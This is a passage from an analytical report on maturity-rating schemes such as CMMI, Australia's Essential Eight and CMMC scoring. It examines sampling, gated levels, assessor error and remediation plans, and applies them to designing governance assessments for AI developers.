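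These counts don't rule out an improvement, because an appraiser learns more from four projects in four kinds of work than from four similar ones, and Campo could not compare how representative the samples were. But the formula did not make appraisers look at more projects, and companies still supplied the list of differences it depended on.

Version 1.2 ended what Schaeffer and colleagues call "level for life" by limiting ratings to three years, compared with two in the Gansler memo. Under CMMI Institute's *CMMI Acquisition Handbook* (2023), a rating lasts three years after a full appraisal and two years after a lighter "sustainment" appraisal. The random sample for a sustainment appraisal comes only from projects in the full appraisal before it. A company that has its sustainment appraisal just before its first rating expires could therefore hold a level for about five years before the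 sample includes any newer project.

From version 1.2, companies that wanted the Defense Department to consider a recent appraisal had to post their disclosure statement on a public website. The SEI also had to accept the results before a company could announce them. Buyers who checked the website could easily catch a company that claimed a level without having been appraised, but one supplier's chief executive told Koch that fewer than 10% of customers asked for proof of its level. Posting is now voluntary, so a missing entry is weak evidence that a company was not appraised. ISACA's *CMMI Acquisition Handbook* (2025) advises government buyers to require every bidder to provide the disclosure statement, the final findings, the performance report, and the appraisal's number and expiry date.

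Lead appraisers can no longer award a level to their own organization, although other team members may still work there. The SEI also introduced special certification for people who award levels 4 and 5, because appraisers had disagreed about what those levels required. According to Campo, 20.6% of appraisals under version 1.1 resulted in level 4 or 5. Under version 1.2, the share was 10% in the first year and 6% to 8% from late 2008 to 2011. Stricter appraisers may well have caused some of this drop. However, the share at level 3 rose from 36% to 65% over the same period, so many newcomers may have wanted only the level that government buyers asked for.

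Version 2.0 took most of the choice away from the company and its appraiser. The company submits a list of its projects, and the CMMI Institute's software draws a random sample from it. The software assigns different practices to different projects, so that no single showcase project can supply all the evidence. CMMI Institute's *CMMI Appraisal* (2025), the current policy on random samples, requires this sampling for every full or sustainment appraisal. The sponsor may ask for a particular project to be included, and the lead appraiser may add others from the list.

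The lead appraiser may also reject two samples before having to accept the third, and the policy does not list acceptable reasons for doing so. Suppose that two of a unit's ten projects would fail, and the system draws three. A single sample would miss both failing projects 47% of the time, but an appraiser who rejected every sample containing one would end up with a clean sample 85% of the time. An appraiser who dislikes the third sample can also start a new appraisal record and wait for a new draw. These options weaken random selection where it is most useful, against dishonest appraisers.

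Companies can also influence the draw through the list, where they mark each topic in the model as eligible, ineligible or not yet performed for each project. CMMI Institute's *Scoping an Organizational Unit for Sampling* (2020) reports many wrong entries, such as projects that had supposedly done no verification although they were well into design. Some of these are surely honest mistakes, but they still remove the project from the draw for that topic. The company also learns the result early, because the lead appraiser must accept the sample at least 30 days before the appraisal begins, according to CMMI Institute's *Randomly Generated Samples* (2023). That gives people time to arrange interviews and to write records that should already have existed.

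Buyers can avoid much of this by checking their own project. Gallagher and Adams advise buyers to ask bidders which processes they will use on the project, write those processes into the contract, and have appraisers check them as the work proceeds. They credit these checks with the eventual success of the program that had looked so bad after eighteen months. No comparison program exists to test that claim, but the appraisers at least examine the work the buyer is paying for.

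### Evidence that appraisals helped

Appraisals could still be useful. *After the Appraisal* (Goldenson and Herbsleb, 1995) reports a survey of people from organizations that had been through an internal assessment one to three years earlier. The 138 replies, an 83% response rate, covered 56 of the 61 assessments in the sample. More than 80% of respondents said the CMM had given useful direction on what to improve first, and only 4% called the assessment counterproductive. Respondents from organizations at higher maturity levels were more likely to report good product quality, productivity and punctuality. However, about a quarter of respondents said that little had changed.

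The respondents were judging their own organizations, and many would have known their organization's maturity level. Someone at level 3 may rate product quality as "good" partly because an appraiser has just said that the process is good. Goldenson and Herbsleb checked for another bias by surveying developers and project managers as well as the staff in charge of process improvement. The groups gave very similar answers, so enthusiasm among the improvement staff does not explain the results. However, both researchers worked at the SEI, which had created the model.

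In *An Empirical Review of Software Process Assessments*, El Emam and Goldenson (1999) reviewed a larger body of studies and concluded that assessments can be an effective tool for improvement. As a warning, they also described a model of the stages through which corporate computing departments develop. It became standard textbook material in the 1970s, but later tests failed to confirm most of its predictions.

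Koch reports one test that did not depend on opinions. Reasoning, a company that inspects software automatically, examined 89 applications. On average, it found no difference in defects between suppliers that claimed a CMM level and those that did not, and suppliers that claimed level 5 had the most defects. After Reasoning sent the code back for repair, only the code from CMM companies improved. The levels were the suppliers' own claims, so this is a poor test of the model. It is a better test of what a buyer could infer from an advertised level, which was very little on the first delivery.

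These findings are consistent with each other if much of the benefit comes from using the results to improve. The organizations in the 1995 survey had sought a diagnosis, and an organization gains nothing from a diagnosis if it hides its worst projects. The survey therefore gives little reason to trust the ratings that companies later obtained to show their customers.

### Drawing the boundary at an AI developer

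An AI developer has even more room to choose its scope, because "model" and "release" are less definite than "project". Suppose a developer tests all its public models but gives its engineers a stronger model four months before anyone outside can use it. If the scope covers only released models, the developer fully meets the earlier criterion of testing for dangerous capabilities before release. Yet an employee could misuse the internal model, a thief could copy it, and it could do damage in the company's own systems. The scope should therefore include models from their first internal use, and the criteria should require tests before that use as well as before release.

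Models that nobody uses yet, or that the developer has shelved, are a harder case. Someone could still steal them, and a shelved model may have failed its tests, which an assessor would want to know. But developers train too many small experimental models for an assessor to examine them all. A size threshold, based, for example, on the computing used in training, would keep the number manageable. It would also give developers a reason to stay just under it, so the assessor should see a list of the models that come close.

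Subsidiaries raise the same problem as the divisions of a software company. A developer might buy a smaller laboratory that releases models under its own name and skips most of the tests. The parent can reasonably leave the laboratory out of an assessment, but then the certificate and every advertisement should name the part of the company that earned the level. If the parent wants to claim the level for the whole group, the assessment has to include the subsidiary.

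Assessors often don't need to sample releases. Suppose a developer made 12 releases in a year and tested all but two. A random sample of three would miss both untested releases 55% of the time. An assessor could instead ask for a dated test log for all 12 and use the random sample only to examine more closely how the developer ran the tests. The criteria should specify whether an updated model under an old name counts as a release, because otherwise a developer could avoid scrutiny by making its riskiest changes as updates. Each assessment period should also start where the last one ended, so that a developer cannot choose a favorable six months to have assessed.

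All of this depends on a complete list of models. In CMMI, the company supplies the list and the computer draws from it, so a project missing from the list cannot be selected. An assessor of an AI developer could compile the list from records the company keeps for other reasons, such as computing bills, logs of which models run on its servers, and public product pages. Because a developer may object that its unreleased models are secret, the assessor can see the names in confidence, while the public statement gives only the number of models in each category, how many the assessor examined, and the reasons for any exclusions.

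Three years is also far too long for such a rating to last. If a developer releases a new model every few months, none of the models that earned the level may still be in use when it expires. It would help if ratings expired after one year, or sooner if the developer buys another laboratory or starts using a model that its existing tests were not designed for.

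## Levels that require every criterion to be met

A gated ladder is the strictest common method for combining dozens of findings about the chosen projects or models into a single level. An organization reaches level k only if it meets every criterion at levels 1 to k. The assessor checks the levels in order, starting at level 1, and stops at the first one with an unmet criterion. The organization's rating is the last level it completed.

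Many scales cover several areas, each with its own criteria at every level. If Lᵢ is the level an organization reaches in area i, its overall level is

L = min(L₁, L₂, …, Lₙ)

An AI developer might be at level 4 for dangerous-capability tests, level 4 for incident reporting and level 1 for protecting its models from theft. If a level requires every criterion to be met, the developer is at level 1 overall, whereas a simple average would put it at level 3.

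### From practices to levels in CMMI

The original CMM assigned each topic to one level: six topics to level 2, seven to level 3, two to level 4 and three to level 5. *The Internal Consistency of Key Process Areas in the Capability Maturity Model* (Jung and Goldenson, 2002) explains that appraisers rated each topic either "Fully Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied". An organization with one unsatisfied level 2 topic was rated level 1, however well it did on the other 17.

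CMMI kept the requirement to meet every criterion for its staged ratings, but its appraisers first grade the individual practices within each topic. Integrated System Diagnostics' *Appraisal Report* (2011) sets out the four grades. A practice is fully implemented if the team has seen an adequate direct product of the work, such as a project plan, and something that confirms it, such as an interview, and has noted no weaknesses. It is largely implemented if the evidence is the same but the team has noted a weakness. A practice with an inadequate direct product, or with nothing to confirm an adequate one, is at best partially implemented. The lowest grade is for practices with no adequate evidence. Both "fully" and "largely" count as passes, so a company can have minor flaws in every practice and still meet the requirement.

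The appraisal in that report shows how much a company can get right and still miss a level. California's court administration had commissioned a case management system from Deloitte Consulting, and serious quality problems had delayed it by about a year. Four appraisers spent five days on the project and graded 336 practices across 17 topics. They found 255 fully implemented, 27 largely, 54 partially, and none in the lowest grade. The project passed on 84% of practices but did not reach level 3.

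Much of the shortfall came from three practices that CMMI requires within every topic: monitoring how well people follow the process, auditing it, and collecting suggestions for improvement. A project that rarely audits its own work therefore tends to fail many topics at once. The appraisers expected that fixing the project-wide weaknesses would bring 12 of the 17 topics up to standard, still too few for level 3.

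### The lowest of eight areas

Australian federal agencies report on eight core cybersecurity measures, known as the Essential Eight. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), an intelligence and cybersecurity agency, chose them and wrote the scale. The measures cover application updates, operating system updates, multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login), administrator accounts, control over which programs can run, Microsoft Office macros, safer settings for browsers and similar software, and backups.

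ASD's *Essential Eight maturity model* (2017) defines levels 0 to 3 by the kind of attacker each addresses. Level 1 is meant to stop attackers who use widely available tools on any victim they can find, level 2 those who put more time into a target, and level 3 those who adapt to a particular target's defenses. ASD advises organizations to bring all eight measures to the same level before moving any higher, because they complement each other.

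Under ASD's guide for assessors, an organization cannot claim a maturity level in an area if even one control there is ineffective, and it cannot claim that level overall if it fails even one area. According to ASD's *Essential Eight maturity model FAQ* (2021), an organization that simply accepts the risk of leaving out a whole area gets level 0 for that area and overall.

The results for 2024–25 show how much the rule lowers the overall figure. IDM reports that 81% of agencies reached level 2 for Office macros but only 34% did so for multi-factor authentication. ASD's *The Commonwealth Cyber Security Posture in 2025* (2026) puts the share that reached level 2 overall at 22%, which is lower still because about a third of the agencies that reached it for multi-factor authentication fell short on something else.

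ASD allows exceptions. Its guide describes an organization that could not update a low-risk server. The organization put other strong protections around the server, made someone responsible for the risk and planned to retire the server within two months. The assessor did not count the missing updates against the organization's level. Another organization left multi-factor authentication off on a cloud service because it expected users to complain, and the assessor refused it the level. Exceptions need formal approval, which should last no longer than a year.

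### What a gate guarantees and what it costs

Requiring every criterion to be met prevents an organization from offsetting a critical gap with good results in easy areas. This matters most when a single weakness is enough to allow an attack or accident. Excellent incident reporting, for example, does not stop a thief from copying an AI model from an unprotected server. The requirement also makes the rating easier to interpret. An honest and accurate Essential Eight rating of level 2 means that all eight defenses are at level 2 or better, whereas an average score of 2 could include defenses below that level.

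The rule also makes a claim easy to refute, since one unmet criterion disproves it. But it makes small lies very valuable. If a contract requires 110 criteria and a contractor meets 109, one false answer wins the whole contract, and a buyer who rechecks ten criteria at random will find the lie only 9% of the time. If getting caught costs the contractor as much as the contract is worth, lying pays on average until the buyer rechecks 55 criteria. A buyer without time to recheck that many should concentrate on the criteria that organizations most often fail, starting in Australia with multi-factor authentication.

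Honest organizations also put pressure on the deciding criterion, and on the assessor's judgment of it. In CMMI that judgment is often whether a document is "adequate", since this can separate a practice that is largely implemented from one that is only partially so. In the Essential Eight it may be whether a substitute control gives "an equivalent level of protection". Neither phrase settles a close case, and the organization will argue hardest over the case that costs it the level. (Regulators in other fields have seen readings bunch just inside a limit for the same reason.)

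*The Best Intentions of SCAMPI V1.1* (Carnegie Mellon, 2005), a presentation by two people involved with the CMMI appraisal method, describes some of the effects. The designers meant the four grades to show appraisal teams where to look harder, but teams were using them to determine the rating mechanically. Some companies turned the readiness review, a check that the appraisal could run efficiently, into a rehearsal that predicted the result. Some appraisers demanded up to four kinds of evidence for every practice in every project, when the method required two. The presenters doubted that the extra paperwork improved accuracy enough to justify its cost. They gave no counts, so it is hard to say how common any of this was.

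Partial progress toward the next level doesn't change the rating. An agency that raises seven areas from level 0 to level 3 and leaves the eighth at 0 has the same overall rating as before. That may be reasonable if the missing defense makes the others easy to bypass, but a manager who can afford to fix only one of two failing areas this year will see no change in the rating. Old technology makes this worse because it can take years to replace. IDM reports that in 2025, 59% of Australian agencies told the government that old technology affected their ability to implement the Essential Eight.

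Ratings can also fall even if security hasn't worsened. ASD tightened the level 2 requirements in November 2023, partly by requiring phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication, and the share of agencies at level 2 dropped. The change may well have been justified, because attackers had improved. But anyone comparing ratings across years needs to know which version of the criteria applied.

One alternative is to publish a profile. CMMI has long offered this option. Osiecki explains that a company can choose an appraisal that gives a separate capability level, from 0 to 3, for each topic it selects. Australia is moving in the same direction. In October 2026 ASD launched the ASD Essentials, which it will maintain alongside the Essential Eight during a transition. Organizations will report area by area under the new framework, according to iTnews' *ASD’s Essential Eight replacement moves away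 from maturity ladder*. ASD presented the change mainly as a response to new threats and a wider range of technology, so the change isn't evidence that the gate had failed.

A profile lets buyers set their own minimum levels, for example by requiring level 2 for protection against theft and accepting lower levels elsewhere. It does not prevent inflated ratings within an area. Lisay (2026), in *Essential Eight maturity ratings will not carry over*, reports that ACS, Australia's professional body for computing, has warned about "fully effective" ratings that nobody can defend.

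### The effect of small errors on a long list

So far the assessor has made no mistakes. Suppose instead that an organization meets all 110 criteria on a list (the number of requirements at CMMC level 2), and that an assessor judges each one correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors. The chance that the organization passes is

0.99¹¹⁰ ≈ 0.33

On average, the assessor wrongly fails a fully compliant organization on 1.1 criteria. Because the level allows no failed criteria, two out of three fully compliant organizations would miss it. For 95% of these organizations to pass, the assessor could make only about one error in every 2,100 judgments.

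Errors in real assessments are not independent. An assessor who misunderstands one criterion will probably misunderstand its neighbors, and some criteria overlap. For example, the Essential Eight lists the same requirement for automatically finding devices under both of its areas for software updates. Assessors also differ. The table holds the average first-look error rate at 1% and varies only how the errors arise or what happens after the first look.

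| Errors on a list of 110 criteria | Compliant organizations that pass |
|---|---|
| Independent | 33% |
| In blocks of ten criteria, all judged rightly or all wrongly | 90% |
| Independent, but 9 in 10 assessors err 0.2% of the time and the tenth errs 8.2% | 72% |
| Independent, with an independent second look at every failed criterion | 99% |
| The same second look, but the second assessor repeats half of the first one's errors | 58% |

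Correlated errors raise the pass rate because the mistakes are concentrated in fewer assessments. But the rating then depends heavily on the assessor. In the third row, 80% of compliant organizations pass if they get a careful assessor, and almost none pass if they get the careless one.

A second look helps far more, provided that the second assessor doesn't simply defer to the first. But rechecking only failed criteria is lopsided, because every correction then favors the organization. An organization that misses one criterion passes by mistake 0.3% of the time with one assessor, and 2% of the time when a second assessor rechecks failures. That is still low, but it assumes that the second assessor is as accurate and impartial as the first. If the organization can pick the second assessor or argue its case unopposed, the rate could be much higher. The second assessor should therefore also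 recheck a random sample of passed criteria.

When a level requires every criterion on a long list to be met, random assessment errors mostly hurt honest organizations. An assessor who knows this, or who has seen good companies fail over minor points, may start to give the benefit of the doubt on every close call. This corrects the pass rate but quietly lowers the standard. A shorter list is a better remedy. With ten criteria and the same 99% accuracy on each, about 90% of compliant organizations pass without any leniency.

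### How reliable maturity ratings are

In 2002 the SEI published a study of whether CMM ratings were reliable. Jung and Goldenson analyzed 676 appraisals from January 2000 to April 2002, all conducted to help companies improve their own processes. They calculated Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how closely the items on a test go together. For N items with an average correlation of r, it is approximately

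α = Nr / (1 + (N − 1)r)

Alpha is close to 1 if organizations that satisfy one topic nearly always satisfy the rest. Jung and Goldenson took 0.9 as the minimum for ratings used in important decisions. The topics fell into three groups (level 2, level 3, and levels 4 and 5 together), and alpha was above 0.9 in each.

This finding concerns internal consistency and does not show that two teams would give the same company the same rating. A team that was too lenient on every topic would also produce a high alpha. The gate also affects alpha. Of the 676 organizations, 583 were at level 2 or above and so, by definition, had satisfied every applicable level 2 topic. All the variation in those topics came from the 93 organizations at level 1. Among the 156 appraisals that went as far as level 4, alpha for the level 2 topics was 1, but only one of those organizations had failed any of them.

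Narrow misses were fairly rare among the 93 failures. For the five level 2 topics in the analysis, an alpha of 0.95 implies an average correlation of about 0.79, so an organization that failed one topic would have failed any given other topic about four times in five. Poorly managed companies may be poor at most things. But appraisers who knew that one bad rating would deny the company its level may also have hesitated to record a single failure, which would produce the same pattern. Jung and Goldenson attribute the high consistency to trained assessors and a standard procedure, but the data can neither confirm nor rule out that explanation.

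They also caution that the results don't extend to all companies, because the sample consisted of organizations that had volunteered for appraisal or whose sponsors required an appraisal. The sponsor also decided whether the team would give ratings.

Agreement between assessors is closer to what a buyer needs to know, and the same study mentions a small test of it. During a pilot of CMMI, two teams independently appraised the same organization against everything required for level 5 and disagreed on 5 of 79 goals, or 6%. Jung and Goldenson call the results remarkably similar, and for most purposes they are. But when a level requires every goal to be met, a single disagreement can be enough to put the organization at two different levels. If the two teams erred independently and equally often, each was wrong on about 3.3% of goals, and at that rate a fully compliant organization would be rated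 as meeting all 79 only 7% of the time.

That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because all five disagreements arose from new parts of the model that the teams found hard to interpret. Clearer wording might have prevented most of the disagreements. This was a single pilot, but having two teams try out each new criterion before a level depends on it would be an easy precaution.

### Which AI governance criteria deserve a gate

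Each added gate increases the chance of a wrong result, so a scale for AI developers should have few gates. Three tests can help choose them. The failure should be severe enough that good work elsewhere cannot make up for it. An assessor should be able to observe whether the developer meets the criterion. Two competent assessors with the same evidence should nearly always agree.

ASD's grades of evidence help with the second test. A policy document or a spoken assurance is poor evidence, a screenshot of a system's settings is fair, and a look at the live settings is good. Excellent evidence comes from trying the control, for instance by attempting to run a program that the system should block. A criterion that an assessor can check only with poor evidence should not decide a level.

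A level might require a developer to complete a fixed list of dangerous-capability tests on each new model before anyone inside or outside the company uses it. If the developer skips a test, it may release a model that helps someone build a weapon, and a good incident report afterwards will not undo that. An assessor can compare the dates in the test logs with the date of first use, use a digital fingerprint to check that the tested model is the one in service, and rerun one or two tests. Assessors should largely agree if the criterion defines what counts as a new model and a completed test. A few cases will still need an exception, such as an urgent fix to a model already in use, so the criteria should state in advance who can approve one and how soon the full tests must follow.

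This requirement passes all three tests, but it guarantees only that the required testing took place, not that it was any good. The scale should therefore specify which tests to run, because a developer that wrote its own list could pass by keeping it short.

A company could fail just as severely on the requirement that employees can stop a dangerous release without harming their careers. But such disputes are rare, and people who suffered for speaking up may have left, so the assessor would have to rely largely on interviews, which a company can rehearse. One assessor might believe a confident head of safety while another believes a former engineer with a grievance. If a level required this criterion, the whole rating would depend on the judgment that assessors are least able to defend. The criterion therefore belongs in the written findings, where an assessor can report conflicting accounts.

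Part of this criterion could become a gate if it were rewritten to require that a named person outside the product team has written authority to stop a release and signs every release record before the model goes into use. Two assessors could easily agree on whether a developer meets that requirement, but the developer could still appoint someone who never stops a release.

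## Points, weights and time to fix gaps

A scale can make its gates less strict by giving organizations partial credit for unfinished work. It can award some points for an incomplete practice, or average the results across areas so that strong areas make up for weak ones. It can also grant provisional status to an organization with a remediation plan, which is a dated list of unmet criteria that the organization promises to fix. The US government applies both points and provisional status to defense contractors, and it publishes the full calculation.

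### How a defense contractor gets its score

A contractor at CMMC level 2 starts with 110 points, one for each security requirement, and subtracts 5, 3 or 1 for each requirement it does not meet:

score = 110 − 5a − 3b − c

Here a, b and c are the numbers of unmet requirements that cost 5, 3 and 1 points. The Defense Department's method dates from 2020, and the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *NIST Requirement Notice* reproduces it. The current regulation, in eCFR's *CMMC Scoring Methodology*, keeps the same weights. (The eCFR is the online edition of US federal regulations.)

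The weights depend on how much damage a gap could do. The deduction is 5 points if the gap could let an attacker take over much of the network or steal sensitive data. One example is failing to limit logins to authorized users, which makes all the other access controls useless. The deduction is 3 points if the effects are confined, as with unencrypted data on a mobile device, and 1 point if they are limited or indirect, as with giving a former employee's username to someone new too soon.

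Of the 110 requirements, 42 are worth 5 points, 14 are worth 3 and 51 are worth 1. Two more are worth either 3 or 5 points. The last is a written security plan for the contractor's systems, which has no point value because an assessor cannot score a contractor without one. A contractor that has the plan but fails everything else loses 313 points and scores −203.

The score therefore doesn't show what percentage of the requirements a contractor meets. A contractor that failed only the 42 five-point requirements would meet 68 of the 110 but score −100. Contractors reported an average score of +51 in 2026, and a contractor with that score could have as few as 13 gaps or as many as 53.

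The method gives very little credit for incomplete practices. The requirements break down into about 320 smaller objectives, and a contractor that misses one objective fails the whole requirement. The two exceptions are multi-factor authentication and encryption. Companies usually introduce multi-factor authentication for administrators and remote users first, so a contractor that has done only that loses 3 points instead of 5. A contractor that encrypts its data with software the government has not validated also loses 3 points, compared with 5 for no encryption.

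A more generous concession counts a requirement with a "temporary deficiency" as met if the contractor has a plan to fix it and is making progress. For example, a software update might invalidate the official approval of an encryption product that the contractor installed correctly. The 2020 method sets no standard time limit for the fix, only what is reasonable given the cost, the risk and the availability of a solution. Contractors are not supposed to use the concession for a requirement they are still introducing, but they may use it for equipment problems that arise while they do so. In a self-assessment, the contractor decides whether a gap is a temporary deficiency or an unfinished requirement, so two companies with the same gap could honestly report scores 5 points apart.

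### Which gaps can wait 180 days

Remediation plans became part of CMMC when the department revised the program. Friedman (2022), in *Defense Dept. contracting official*, reports that the department intended from early on to set a threshold for using them. Under the rule now in the eCFR, a contractor with unmet requirements can get "conditional" level 2 status if it passes three tests:

- Its score is at least 80% of the number of requirements, which means 88 out of 110.
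- None of its gaps costs more than 1 point, except that it may have encryption without government validation.
- None of its gaps is on a short list of requirements that cannot wait.

That list consists of the security plan and five one-point requirements, which cover connections to outside systems, information on public websites, escorts for visitors, records of who enters the building, and control of keys and similar devices. All five belong to a set of basic safeguards that the government requires more widely. The other safeguards in that set are worth 3 or 5 points, so a contractor cannot postpone those either. In total, 63 of the 110 requirements cannot be postponed.

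Two contractors with almost the same number of gaps can fare very differently.

| | Contractor A | Contractor B |
|---|---|---|
| Unmet requirements | Four 5-point, two 3-point, ten 1-point | Fifteen 1-point |
| Share of requirements met | 94 of 110 (85%) | 95 of 110 (86%) |
| Points lost | 20 + 6 + 10 = 36 | 15 |
| Score | 74 | 95 |
| Conditional status | No | Yes, unless a gap is on the short list |

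If contractor A fixes three of its five-point gaps, its score rises to 89, above the threshold, but it still cannot get conditional status because one five-point and two three-point gaps remain. A contractor with a single five-point gap scores 105 and doesn't qualify, while one with 22 minor gaps scores 88 and does. Partial credit for multi-factor authentication would not help either, because a three-point gap also rules out conditional status.

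The score therefore matters much less than it seems to, because the rule requires contractors to close the most serious gaps whatever their score and uses points only for the rest. *CMMC Phase II Rollout Suspension*, by the consulting firm BDO, explains that contractors mark each requirement as met or not met in a government system, which calculates the score and disables the submit button if they fall short. This prevents arithmetic errors, but it also shows the person filling in the form which answers are keeping the company from a contract.

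A 2025 rule in the Federal Register allows the government to award contracts to contractors with conditional status. That status expires after 180 days unless the contractor fixes every gap and passes a second assessment in that time. If it expires, a contractor that had an outside assessment can't win further contracts at that level until it earns a new status. According to the Defense Department's chief information officer, final status lasts three years from the date of the conditional status, so fixing gaps slowly doesn't extend it.

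The second assessment covers only the gaps in the plan. Contractors that did the first assessment themselves also do the second, and this is now the usual route because the outside-assessment phase is suspended. The same people who had an interest in getting conditional status can therefore declare the gaps fixed. The section of the rule on remediation plans also doesn't forbid a second conditional status after the first expires. An AI governance scale that borrowed this system should at least prevent the same gap from appearing in two plans in a row.

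### One AI developer, two scoring rules

Suppose an AI developer is at level 4 for dangerous-capability tests, incident reporting, release approval and staff training, but at level 1 for protecting its models from theft. Its average is 17/5 = 3.4, but the gated ladder's weakest-area rule puts it at level 1.

The developer now spends three months on paperwork in its four strong areas. It adds metrics to its training program, writes a longer policy on incident reports and schedules annual reviews of both. Such work is fairly common before assessments. The Cyber AB (2026), the body that authorizes CMMC assessors, says its own staff prepared for an assessment partly by running exercises "solely to satisfy assessment expectations". If the paperwork lifts the four areas to level 5, the developer's average rises to 4.2, but its models are as easy to steal as before.

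| What the developer reports | Average | Weakest area |
|---|---|---|
| The truth: 4, 4, 4, 4, 1 | 3.4 | 1 |
| The truth after more paperwork: 5, 5, 5, 5, 1 | 4.2 | 1 |
| A false 3 for protection against theft: 4, 4, 4, 4, 3 | 3.8 | 3 |

The false claim in the last row raises the developer's score by 0.4 under the average and by two levels under the weakest-area rule. If a contract requires level 3, the developer qualifies under the average without lying but would have to lie to qualify under the weakest-area rule. Averaging reduces the incentive to lie in this case, but only because the buyer has agreed to accept a developer with badly protected models.

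The two rules also require different inspections. Under a simple average, a two-level lie about any area adds 0.4 to the overall score, so an inspector has no particular reason to check one area before another. Under the weakest-area rule, only lies about areas below the level the developer wants can help it reach that level. An inspector checking a claim to level 3 therefore needs to confirm only that each area is at level 3 or higher, and doesn't need to decide whether release approval deserves a 4 or a 5.

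The inspector should start with the area that has the lowest reported score. A developer that expects this may claim a 4 for protection against theft, so that its five areas all look the same. The inspector should also compare the report with last year's and look closely at any area whose score has jumped, as well as areas where real improvement is expensive, because a false claim saves the most money there. For example, preventing the theft of models probably costs much more than rewriting a training policy.

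### Making it affordable to admit a gap

The main argument for provisional status is that it gives organizations less reason to hide small gaps. In the earlier example, a developer bids for a $10 million contract, the buyer checks one supplier in ten, and a developer caught making a false report loses $10 million. The developer has one gap that would cost $1 million to fix. If the level allows no gaps, an honest report is worth nothing, and a false one is worth $8 million on average.

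If the buyer offers provisional status, the honest developer wins the contract, spends $1 million on the repair and keeps $9 million. A false report is still worth $8 million, so honesty now pays better. More generally, a lie that leaves the gap unfixed is worth 10 − 20p million dollars, where p is the chance of detection. Honesty therefore pays better once p exceeds 5%, compared with the earlier threshold of 50%. Few schemes could increase their inspections enough to have the same effect.

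Contractors' incentive to lie doesn't change for gaps they cannot postpone fixing. Contractor A would need six false answers to get conditional status, while contractor B can probably get it by answering truthfully. Government inspectors with limited time should therefore concentrate on the 63 requirements that contractors cannot postpone, especially those that are expensive to meet.

Security staff face a similar problem inside the company. The Cyber AB notes that when they report a gap to their managers, they may appear to be admitting that they did their jobs badly. It found that its own self-assessment had been less rigorous than the practice assessment and government assessment that followed. The Cyber AB has an interest in promoting outside assessments, but it had little to gain by criticizing its own self-assessment. A plan with a budget and a deadline lets staff present a fix along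 with the gap, although no one seems to have measured whether they report more gaps as a result.

A buyer that accepts no gaps may also find very few honest suppliers. MeriTalk reports that in the 2026 survey of defense contractors, only 1% called themselves completely ready for certification, and the average contractor put itself at 70%. Readiness is vague, and some contractors may have been thinking of missing documents rather than missing security. The Small Business Administration estimated that getting ready costs a small business that assesses itself about $388,600, which is a lot to spend before winning a contract. Provisional status lets a company with only minor gaps finish some of the work after it has income from the contract.

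Points also show progress that a gate hides. If contractor A fixes one five-point gap a month, its score goes from 74 to 79 to 84, and its managers can see that their spending is having an effect. Law360's *How DOD Can Improve Flexibility Under Proposed Cyber Rule* argued for going further by giving contractors credit for how they were improving their security. It also warned that 180 days would go by quickly. That is a fair concern for a company that has to replace old equipment, but a longer deadline would also leave the gap open longer.

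### Small gaps that add up

Adding points assumes that the damage from each gap doesn't depend on the other gaps. A contractor that allows unlimited login attempts, simple passwords and the reuse of old passwords loses 3 points. Each gap may well be minor by itself, but together they make it much easier to guess a password. The contractor would still score 107 and could put all three gaps in a remediation plan.

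The weights also reflect the Defense Department's judgment, because the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which wrote the requirements, did not rank them. Having a process for handling security incidents is worth 5 points and testing it is worth only 1, so a contractor can lose very little for never finding out whether its process works.

Managers who want a higher score will look for the points that take the least work. Contractor A can get from 74 to 84 by fixing two serious gaps or all ten minor ones. If the minor ones need only some new documents, it will probably start with those. This is reasonable for a company with a target of 84, but it means a score that rises every year is weak evidence that serious gaps are closing. The conditional-status rule partly corrects for this, because under it no number of minor repairs makes up for one serious gap.

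### Plans that stay open

Provisional status works only if organizations carry out their plans. In the example above, a developer that never had to make its $1 million repair would report the gap honestly and keep the whole $10 million. The buyer would know about the gap, but the developer would not fix it.

There is little public evidence on how often organizations fix gaps on time. US federal agencies have used remediation plans for their own systems for many years. The USDA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of Plan of Action and Milestones (POA&Ms) Process* (2026) examined how the Department of Agriculture handled these plans between October 2023 and May 2025. It found that the department's agencies were not recording required information, such as completion dates and milestones, and that the chief information officer's (CIO's) office did not make sure they fixed weaknesses promptly.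 The CIO's office blamed a shortage of resources. It had no controls to keep the records up to date and no temporary measures to reduce the risk in the meantime.

On paper, the department's procedure was quite good. It called for a responsible person, a cost estimate, a deadline, evidence of completion, and monthly reviews that could reopen a plan if the evidence was too weak. The inspectors withheld the detailed findings because attackers might use them, so outsiders can't tell how many plans ran late. But nobody can calculate an on-time rate for plans without completion dates, because there is no date to measure them against.

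More encouragingly, the Department of Veterans Affairs said in response to a critical audit that it had cut the number of remediation plans over a year old by 93% in fiscal 2025, according to FedScoop. That would be a large improvement if it came from repairs, but the department did not say how many plans it started with, and a backlog can also shrink without repairs. The Department of Agriculture, for instance, lets managers formally accept a risk instead of fixing it. A scheme that publishes closure figures should separate the gaps that organizations fixed from those they accepted, merged or gave a new deadline.

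For defense contractors, the figures show only how many held each status at one time. In February 2026 there were 896 final level 2 certificates and 36 conditional ones, according to Elevate Consult's *CMMC Town Hall Reveals Critical Level 2 Updates for Defense Contractors* (2026). Conditional certificates were about 4% of the total, but this understates how many contractors use them, because a conditional certificate lasts six months at most and a final one lasts three years. A low count could mean that contractors fix their gaps quickly, that they let the status expire, or that most of them wait until they have no gaps before they hire an assessor. The department could settle this by publishing how many of each month's conditional certificates became final within 180 days.

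A federal agency can usually keep operating a system even if it doesn't complete its remediation plan, whereas a contractor automatically loses its status if it misses the deadline. Evidence from agencies may therefore make contractors' plans look worse than they are. But the deadline is a much weaker safeguard when contractors confirm their own repairs. A scheme could accept self-assessments at the start and still require someone else to check the repairs, which would take fairly little work because the list of gaps is short.

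### A gated level beside a profile

A scheme can combine a gate with partial credit by using the gate to set the level and publishing the area scores next to it. The AI developer in the example would then be at "level 1 (4, 4, 4, 4, 1)". After its three months of paperwork it would be at "level 1 (5, 5, 5, 5, 1)", and any buyer could see that the extra work had not improved the weak area. If it improved its protection against theft instead, it would move to "level 3 (4, 4, 4, 4, 3)".

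The profile can also show progress within an area. If level 2 for protection against theft has ten criteria and the developer meets seven of them, the profile can include "7 of 10 toward level 2". A manager can then show a year's progress, and buyers can still see from the level that the area is not good enough. These counts should never affect the level, or developers would start meeting the easiest criteria to raise it.

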